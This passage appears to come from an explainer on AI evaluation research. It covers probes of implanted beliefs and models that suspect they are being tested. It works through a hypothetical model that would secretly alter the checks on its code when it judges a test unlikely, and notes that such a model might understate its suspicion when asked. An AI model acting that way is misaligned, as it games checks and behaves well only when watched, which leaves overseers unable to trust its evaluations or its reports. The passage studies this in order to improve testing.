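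Slocum and colleagues also probed the models' internals. Simple probes trained on ordinary facts usually classified the implanted claims as true, even when the claims came only from a prompt. Stricter probes could still distinguish most of them from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove disbelief, since the probes might have detected some quirk of the invented documents. Similarly, a person's memory of something they read in a strange magazine may differ from their other memories even if they believe it.

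### When a model suspects a test

A model may also act on its credence that someone is testing it. Suppose a model can finish a programming task by secretly altering the checks on its work. It behaves as if getting away with this had a value of 1 and getting caught in a test had a value of −10. If t is its credence that it is in a test, cheating has a positive expected value only when 1 − t > 10t, which means t is below about 0.09. Its t might be 0.5 in an artificial-looking test and 0.02 in ordinary use, so it would not cheat in the test but would cheat whenever it could in ordinary use.

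How much researchers learn from good behaviour depends on how often their tests make the model suspicious. If t is above 0.09 in half of the tests, this model has about a one in a million chance of getting through 20 of them without cheating, so 20 clean results are excellent evidence that a model isn't like this one. If t is above 0.09 in 95% of the tests, the chance is 36%, and 20 clean results raise the odds that a model isn't like this one by a factor of less than three.

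Bad behaviour can also be less informative when a model suspects that the situation isn't real. A model might lie in a story it takes for a game but not to a real customer. Ren and colleagues therefore left out silly or obviously fictional examples and avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which can make a prompt look like a test.

Researchers could measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested by showing it the same prompt in a separate conversation and asking how likely the prompt is to be a test. They could then check whether the model behaves better as this probability rises, much as Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's treatment decisions followed its stated probability of disease. If it does, its behaviour on the prompts it considers least likely to be tests is the best guide to how it behaves outside tests. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects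 a test might have a reason to understate its suspicion, as a churchgoer might exaggerate his faith to a researcher.
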